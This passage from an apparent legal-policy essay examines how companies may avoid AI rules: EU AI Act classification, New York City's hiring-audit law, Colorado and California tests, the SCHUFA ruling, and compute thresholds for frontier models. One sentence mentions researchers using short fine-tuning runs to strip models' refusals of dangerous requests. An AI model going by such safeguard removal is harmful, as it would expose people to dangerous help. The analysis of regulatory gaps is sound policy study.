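Article 25 prevents some gaps in responsibility, but it can also benefit vendors that state a narrow purpose. Once the customer becomes the provider, the original vendor no longer counts as the provider of that system, though it must normally still supply technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A small employer could therefore be responsible for documenting a model it did not build, without any right to the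 vendor's help. The Omnibus introduced fines for vendors that fail to cooperate when required, but these fines do not apply to vendors exempt from the duty.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) identifies a related difficulty with agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The Act, it argues, assumes that a system's limits and each company's role are reasonably clear when the system is deployed. An agent told to "fill the vacancy in accounts" might search for candidates, compare their CVs and invite three of them to interviews, even if neither the vendor nor the employer had specified that it should rank people.

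The Omnibus takes a different approach to general-purpose tools in its new ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying that it never intended the use. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI that ranks job applicants, but it would be harder to apply, because a request to compare two CVs may come from a recruiter or from a student who wants advice on layout.

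### Human layers, research and early launches

Yew and colleagues predict that some firms will add a "human veneer" so that a system seems less autonomous. They ask whether a tool is an AI system at all if it only gives advice that people are free to ignore. The argument that it isn't looks weak, because the definition lists recommendations among the outputs of AI systems. A veneer is also unlikely to keep a system out of the high-risk category. In the draft, the European Commission says human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and a provider cannot make a system low-risk merely by requiring human review. Review matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

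A vendor would gain little by instead running the ranking on servers outside Europe, because Article 2 applies the Act to foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU. Recital 22 gives preventing circumvention as one reason for this rule. It is harder to say whether the Act applies when a consultant outside the EU reads the ranking and sends a European client their own recommendation. If the consultant repeats the top five names, the client is plainly using the system's output. If the consultant interviews those five and recommends two, the answer is less obvious, although the ranking still determined who got an interview.

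The research exemption in Article 2 covers only systems that have no purpose besides scientific research and development. It would not cover a commercial hiring tool that a university also studied. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A vendor could therefore develop its program on old applications without following the high-risk rules, but this exclusion would not cover a trial on current job applicants.

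Yew and colleagues offer two precedents for abuse of research exemptions. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific whaling, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In US patent law, several defendants claimed that profitable activities were experimental use, and the courts rejected their arguments. These precedents show that firms and governments do claim research exemptions for activities that don't qualify, and that a court can reject the claim if somebody brings a case.

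A vendor may not need any of these arguments if it launches early enough, because a system already on the market when the relevant duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

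The delay therefore gave vendors another sixteen months to launch hiring tools that may never have to comply. Launching a product before a deadline is not avoision in itself, since legislators chose the rule, but it gives the vendor a reason to describe each later update as minor. If the vendor replaces the language model behind its similarity score, it could call the update minor because the formula and the screens are the same. An authority could respond that the most influential part of the design has changed.

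### The argument over self-classification

One argument for letting providers decide whether their systems are exempt is that many systems in the areas Annex III covers are harmless. The Commission's examples of exempt recruitment tools include one that schedules interviews and one that sends applicants an acknowledgement with their name and pronouns. Making each provider wait for an official's approval would take time and money and do little to protect applicants. The provider also knows its system better than an official does at the start.

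Governments may not have enough qualified staff to approve every system either. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk rules partly because countries were slow to set up supervisory arrangements. Patent offices examine every application before granting a patent, but the application for the music recommendation system took more than seven years, and the applicant at least had a reason to keep answering the examiner's questions. A vendor of hiring software might well abandon a useful product if it had to wait that long.

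Critics object that the company with the most to gain from an exemption is the one that grants it. Gasiola and colleagues argue that letting providers and deployers measure risk themselves could lead them to underclassify their systems. Yew and colleagues cite several other scholars who criticise the self-assessed exemptions. Underclassification does not require much dishonesty. A product manager who sincerely believes that a tool only "helps recruiters prioritise" may never ask an engineer how often recruiters look beyond the first page.

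The threat of a fine may be too weak to correct this for small companies, whose maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A vendor with fifty employees and €8 million in revenue could be fined at most €240,000. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association with an interest in a high estimate, puts the initial cost of compliance for a company of that size at €320,000 or more. Being caught would cost the vendor more than the fine, because an authority could also make it comply or withdraw its product. But if the vendor thinks an inspection is unlikely, claiming a doubtful exemption could still be cheaper.

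The Omnibus extended the lower cap on fines to "small mid-caps", companies too large for the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million.

Clearer guidance would help providers who want to classify their systems honestly. The European Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission's summary page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still refers to the guidelines as a draft. The newsletter article *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

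Guidance will have less effect on providers who prefer not to ask. Authorities could deal with some of them by picking exempted systems at random from the database and testing what they do. This would be far cheaper than approving every system in advance, and would give other providers a reason to take their assessments seriously. Random testing would miss vendors that keep their systems out of the database by defining the purpose narrowly. To find those vendors, authorities would have to ask employers what software they use to choose whom to interview.

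## Hiring and credit tools that are said only to assist a human

Under the EU AI Act, an authority can consult the vendor's brochure to determine a hiring program's intended purpose. But some other laws apply only when software replaces a human decision or strongly shapes it, which depends largely on how the customer uses the software. If two employers bought the same CV-ranking program and only one had recruiters who relied heavily on the ranking, only that employer would have to comply with such a law.

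### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring and promotion tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It applies if an employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The employer must then have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

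The auditor compares groups of applicants by their impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a low ratio must publish the result but may keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law against discrimination.

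"Substantially assist" could describe almost any ranking that a recruiter looks at. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gave the phrase a much narrower meaning in its final rules of April 2023. An employer's use of a score counts only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the score alone
- gives the score more weight than any other single criterion
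- uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's own judgement

DCWP's first draft, in September 2022, also covered using a score to "modify" such a conclusion, but the department dropped that word in December. The final rules broadened the range of software covered. Both drafts had included only models whose makers refined them through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and the final rules removed this condition. An employer therefore gains much more by arguing about how its recruiters use the software than about how it works.

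Suppose an employer gives every applicant an interview and a written test, then combines those marks with the program's score. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If the score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each, the law probably does not apply, although the score may still decide who gets the job. Interviewers often give similar marks to everyone. Under the second set of weights, if all the interview and test marks fall between 70 and 80, the interview and the test can each separate two applicants by at most 3.5 points in the total. Program scores that range from 20 to 95 can separate them by up to 22.5 points.

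Another employer might keep its formula and change only its account of what its recruiters do. It might invite the top forty of four hundred applicants based on the ranking alone. DCWP confirms in its published answers to common questions that the law covers such screening as well as the final choice. But the employer could say that its recruiters also read the covering letters and give them equal weight, and nobody outside the company could easily tell whether they do.

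The answers also exclude software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because the people it finds or invites have not yet applied for a specific job. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat some such tools as high-risk, so the city's definition is narrower on this point.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

Employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them, and they do not have to report the decision. In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers tried to find out how many complied. They began with companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added some large providers of internships, removed those far from New York, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the companies' websites and two job sites for audit reports and notices. They spent up to thirty minutes on each employer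 but did not submit applications.

They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, where employers may use different software from shops or warehouses.

The 95% of these employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law, because they may not have used tools that the law covers. If only the 14 employers with audits used such tools, every employer that had to publish an audit did so. If all 267 used them, about 5% did. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding no audit, only some of which involve a violation.

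| Why the students found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It used no such tool | No |
| It sent the notice by email or post | No, the rules allow this |
| It decided that its tool was outside the definition | Only if it was wrong |
| It used a tool within the definition but did not know about the law | Yes |
| It was still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it was already using the tool |
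| It had an audit and kept the results private | Yes, if it was using the tool |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. These replies are the best evidence that employers relied on the definition, but they do not show how many used a ranking tool and concluded that the definition did not cover it. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, which is a change in practice rather than in how the practice is described.

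A few employers came closer to relabelling their tools. One published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That alone does not take a tool outside the law, which also applies when an employer gives the tool's score the most weight.

Employers also have a reason to withhold audits, because the results could help someone sue. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that figure, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Using such a tool without publishing the audit is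 a plain violation, so these cases are not avoision. The auditors' accounts don't reliably show how common this is. But withholding an audit could save an employer money, since *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost far more.

### The Comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. It is therefore unsurprising that DCWP told the City Council it had not received a significant number of complaints.

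The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Neither review could therefore have caught an employer that wrongly decided the law did not apply to it.

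DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised changes including interviews and demonstrations of the software, which would help show how recruiters use a score. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Applicants who never learn that a program ranked them will not know to complain, so employers that decide the law does not cover them will mostly avoid investigation.

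The department may have become more willing to investigate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a tougher approach from the Federal Trade Commission, with more staff and a new data analysis division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. With the city's backing, the study might get employers to describe their hiring process, which the students who searched public websites could not do.

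### How much influence is enough?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a much wider test. It covered an AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, an important decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar matter. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. An employer could not have escaped this test by cutting the score's weight from 40% to 30%, because 30% is enough to change who gets a job.

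The Act never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 the legislature passed SB 26-189 to replace it. This followed two years and three legislative sessions of attempts to amend the Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, told CBS News (2026) that the state's approach had been "pretty aggressive". The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

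The new law covers technology that processes personal data and that a business uses to "materially influence" a decision of this kind, which according to the National Law Review (2026) means playing a meaningful role in the decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes the new law as narrower than the original, but it would probably still cover a ranking that recruiters regularly consult.

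Colorado made a larger cut to companies' duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the law no longer requires impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable outcomes, correct wrong data and offer meaningful human review. These lighter duties give a company less reason to argue that its software falls outside the law. New York City, by contrast, kept its audit requirement and left employers room to argue about the definition.

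Human review is one of the duties in Colorado, but in California it can take a business outside the state's privacy rules altogether. The California rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and businesses that already use such technology must comply from January 2027. An early draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed that part before it adopted the rules in 2025.

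A business is now outside the rules if its reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves a list without reading it would not meet these conditions, but a trained recruiter who considers every case might, even if they almost always agree with the program.

California's separate regulations against employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision. A ranking tool with a competent reviewer could easily fall under these regulations but not the privacy rules. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) calls the position of the state's employers "increasingly complex".

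Workday, a large vendor of human resources software, reportedly preferred state bills that would cover a tool only if it was the "controlling" factor in a decision. A 2023 California bill, AB 331, used this term but did not pass. There is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, because a vendor cannot know how much weight each customer will give a score, and a low threshold could cover software that hardly affects anyone. But a "controlling" test would exclude a large part of the market. According to *Null Compliance*, no vendor in 2024 appeared to offer a tool that completely replaced human discretion in hiring.

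The table applies each test to a ranking that counts for 30% of a hiring decision. Two other criteria count for 35% each, and a trained recruiter is free to disagree with the result.

| Rule | Test | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employer relies on the score alone, weights it most, or uses it to overrule | Probably not |
| Colorado, 2024 version | "Substantial factor" | Yes |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "Materially influence" | Probably |
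| California privacy rules | "Replace" or "substantially replace" | No |
| California employment rules | "Facilitates" | Yes |
| Bills that Workday reportedly preferred | "Controlling factor" | Probably not |

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The test in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) looks even easier to escape. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. If any human involvement meant that a decision was not solely automated, a company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result.

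In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in which one company produced the score and another made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

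The court held that SCHUFA's scoring could itself be an automated decision. It checked three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but one of its recitals says that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The court considered this broad enough to include calculating a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and it was automated.
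3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

The second step matters because it determines whether the processing counts as solely automated. No human took part in the score, but a bank employee may have taken part in the refusal, and the processing would then not be solely automated if the refusal were the decision.

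In support of this reading, the court reasoned that if the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to explain, but it generally would not have the information. Splitting the work between two companies would then leave OQ without the explanation she is legally entitled to, which the court called a risk of "circumventing" Article 22. In the terms used for the AI Act, this is restructuring, though nothing in the judgment suggests that SCHUFA had arranged its business to avoid Article 22.

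The ruling did not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The court also did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal. This is easy to establish for a bank that refuses 97% of applicants with a low score, but harder for one that refuses 60%.

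The European test depends on what lenders do with low scores, so the same SCHUFA score could be a decision when one bank uses it and advice when another does. SCHUFA could fairly complain that its legal duties now depend on its customers' behaviour, and New York City's rule has a similar difficulty. But a court can check how lenders treat low scores by looking at their loan records, while an inspector in New York can learn much less from the weights an employer states.

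Later rulings have built on the judgment. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had found no automated decision because an adviser made the final choice. The higher court set that ruling aside because whether the decision was automated depended on how far the estimate determined what advisers did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU court held that a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

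The same reasoning probably extends to hiring, since the GDPR's examples of automated decisions include "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". If an employer almost always rejects applicants below a certain rank, the ranking could count as the decision even though a recruiter sends the rejection letters. If the vendor only processes data on the employer's instructions, most of the resulting duties would fall on the employer.

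### Does a human reviewer reduce the risk?

A definition that excludes tools with a human reviewer makes sense only if the reviewer corrects a good share of the tool's mistakes. Yew and colleagues doubt this, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. They also cite an argument that companies can sometimes avoid US medical device rules by having a doctor or nurse review the software's output. The bank data in the SCHUFA case support their doubt, at least for lending, since a low score nearly always led to a refusal. But this doesn't prove that the lenders were careless, because they may have considered the score and reasonably agreed with it.

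Experiments can test whether people are influenced by an AI's recommendation or would have made the same choice without it. Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The participants were not hiring for a real job. A real recruiter might be more careful if they have to work with the new employee, but might also be more rushed if they have hundreds of applications to review.

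Managers do sometimes overrule software. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied fifteen companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner. These managers were clearly exercising the judgement that a rule like California's requires, but by this measure their results were worse. How long employees stay doesn't measure whether the hiring was fair, though, and a manager's exceptions could still correct a bias in the test.

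Reviewers also tend to see only part of the output. Suppose the CV program ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 40, rejecting 10 of them. The other 360 applicants failed because of the ranking alone, and if the program wrongly placed Ana at number 200, the recruiter will never find out. Yet the review looks like real oversight, because the recruiter disagreed with a quarter of the program's recommendations. An inspector who wants to know whether the human review matters should ask how many of the 360 applications anyone opened.

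## Frontier models defined by training compute

The hiring laws in New York City and California depend on how closely a recruiter follows a score, which is hard for an inspector to observe. Laws on the most powerful AI models mostly use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has usually produced a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. The developer can't change the figure by marketing the model differently, but it still has to decide which operations count as training, and sometimes whose operations they were.

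### The legal tests

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of an unusual characteristic, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used less compute.

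EU negotiators agreed on this figure in December 2023. It was roughly half the training compute that outside researchers estimated for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The usual American figure, 10^26, comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. No known model had used that much compute when Biden signed the order.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model partly by a training threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the other conditions: the model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only on weather records would probably fall outside the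 law. A developer's description therefore still matters a little. A company could call its coding model specialised, for example, but it would have trouble persuading anyone if the model had been trained on much of the public internet.

The law then divides developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when releasing one. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

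New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315, which likewise combines a 10^26 test with a revenue condition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws.

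Under the revenue condition, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a frontier model without taking on the heavier duties. New York's original text would have covered such a company, because it defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state replaced this definition with the $500 million revenue test in early 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

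### Estimating a model's training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numerical settings that training adjusts. When the model makes a prediction about a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a standard estimate:

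training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The model's training compute is nearly ten times the European threshold but 4% below the American one. The company then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If this takes another 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which passes the American threshold and makes the model a frontier model.

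The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters in total, an outsider who used that number in the formula would get 4.8 × 10^26, five times the correct figure.

Even the developer's own estimate involves choices. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed, which can add up to two operations per parameter for each token. Replacing the 6 in the formula with an 8 gives 1.28 × 10^26 for the original run alone. California's definition refers to the computing power used in training, so the recalculation should probably count. But the statute does not prescribe a method, and a company that relied on the standard formula would get an estimate just under the threshold.

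Outsiders could estimate training compute from the hardware instead. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 139 days, they perform about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. But the 40% is usually a guess. At 35% the total would be 8.4 × 10^25, and at 45% it would be 1.08 × 10^26, so someone who knew the exact number of chips and dates still couldn't tell whether the law applied.

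California's legislature seems to have anticipated some of this. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the calculation is, and whether anyone besides the developer can check it. Developers can readily tell in advance whether a threshold based on an operation count will cover them, but outsiders have difficulty checking the count because developers usually keep it secret.

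### Which operations count as training

SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose and with much less compute. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by counting only the original run.

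Suppose the company releases its model after the original run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations, then updates it twice, using 3 × 10^24 operations each time. The second update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, so that version is a frontier model even though no single run used enough compute to qualify by itself. Giving each version a new name would not change this. The count starts again only if the company trains a new model from scratch.

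Reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from only one in five of its attempts, producing them would take 6.25 × 10^24 of the 10^25 operations in the example, and learning would take the other 3.75 × 10^24. A company that called the production "inference", the usual word for running a finished model, and left it out of its count would report a total of 9.975 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. This relabelling looks weak against a statute that names reinforcement learning, since the attempts are a necessary part of the method.

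The company has a better argument about synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. If an older model with 400 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens for the new one, that took about 8 × 10^24 operations. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the company could argue that it was using the old model and not yet training the new one. This argument is weaker in the EU, because Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

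The table shows how these choices affect the same model.

| What the company counts | Total operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, standard formula | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Original run and learning from attempts, but not producing them | 9.975 × 10^25 | No |
| Original run and writing the synthetic data | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Original run and all reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |
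| Original run, synthetic data and all reinforcement learning | 1.14 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Original run with recalculation | 1.28 × 10^26 | Yes |

The accounting choices in the table matter only for models fairly close to the threshold, so they would not help a company whose model used 3 × 10^26 operations. A patent drafter, by contrast, could add a processor to nearly any software claim.

A company near the line may be able to stay under it by training slightly less, without creative accounting. If it trained on 36 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the original run would take 8.64 × 10^25 operations, and the full reinforcement learning would bring the total to 9.64 × 10^25. The model would probably be almost as capable. This is a redesign, because the company has done less training, but the change is so slight that the public gets little from it. If many companies did this, their models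 would bunch just below 10^26, as taxpayers' reported incomes sometimes bunch just below the start of a higher tax rate. Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed to check for this pattern.

Two other uses of compute can make a product more capable without counting toward the threshold. Researchers may run thousands of small experiments to find a better training method, but "original training run" most naturally means only the run that produced the model. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which often improves the answers but happens after training. A company could therefore spend far more on compute every year while each of its models stays under the threshold.

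### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the company uses its model trained with 1.06 × 10^26 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens, and trains a student with 40 billion active parameters on them. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula. Generating the tokens takes another 8 × 10^24, for a total of 1.04 × 10^25.

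The student model is just over the EU's threshold, but only because the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher model, which was about ten times as much as everything else combined. Even with synthetic data generation included, the student used only about a tenth of the compute that would make it a frontier model under California's definition.

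New York first tried to cover distilled models separately. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million, according to the National Law Review. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause, so under the final text a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

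The clause would have raised the same accounting question in dollars. If a company rents the chips from the earlier example at $2 an hour each, training the student costs about $3.3 million. Including the teacher's writing brings the total to about $14 million. Whether the student crossed the $5 million threshold would have depended on who paid for the writing and whether that cost counted.

The amendment also made the law harder to avoid by removing a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. Training the 1.06 × 10^26-operation model costs about $147 million at $2 per chip-hour but about $96 million at $1.30, so the original definition would not have covered the same model if it were trained at the lower price.

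Without the distillation clause, a student model can learn much of what makes its teacher useful, and perhaps dangerous, without counting as a frontier model. There was still a fair case for dropping the clause. Text written by AI is all over the internet, and a small developer may not know how much of its training data came from a frontier model. Someone would also have to decide when the student's capabilities were "similar" to the teacher's.

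The effect depends on who does the distilling. A company that trained the teacher is already a frontier developer, so it keeps its company-wide duties even if it sells only the student, but these laws don't require it to publish a release report for the student. A rival that buys the teacher's outputs through a paid service may never have trained a frontier model, in which case it has no duties under these laws.

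### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its parameters, and another company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. A cumulative count for the fine-tuned model is 1.22 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. If only the second company's own compute is counted, the total is 2% of that threshold.

California uses both counts. It defines a frontier model by cumulative compute, so the fine-tuned model appears to qualify. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute on the model to meet the 10^26 test. The law therefore doesn't cover the second company, although its product may be a frontier model. In New York, companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are also not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's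 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A third of 1.2 × 10^26 is 4 × 10^25, so the second company would need to use twenty times as much compute to reach the limit.

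SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuned models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

The table shows whether a second company would take on a developer's duties under each rule, depending on how much compute it adds to the published model.

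| Rule | 2 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU one-third rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | Yes |

A purely cumulative rule would be hard to defend because it would make a university group that fine-tuned the model for a week responsible for assessing the catastrophic risks of a system that cost somebody else well over $100 million. California's own-compute test avoids this but leaves a gap, because compute is a poor measure of what fine-tuning can do. Researchers have used very short fine-tuning runs to stop models from refusing dangerous requests. The original developer must report on the model it released, but neither SB 53 nor the one-third rule requires anyone to report on a version whose safeguards a small company has removed.

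The EU's rule is also hard to apply when the second company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission's guidelines set the limit at a third of the legal threshold instead of a third of the original model's compute. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a twelfth of the correct limit in the example. A company that added 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore be a provider if it had no figure for the original compute, but not if it had a credible estimate of 1.2 × 10^26. This gives the company a reason to produce a high estimate.

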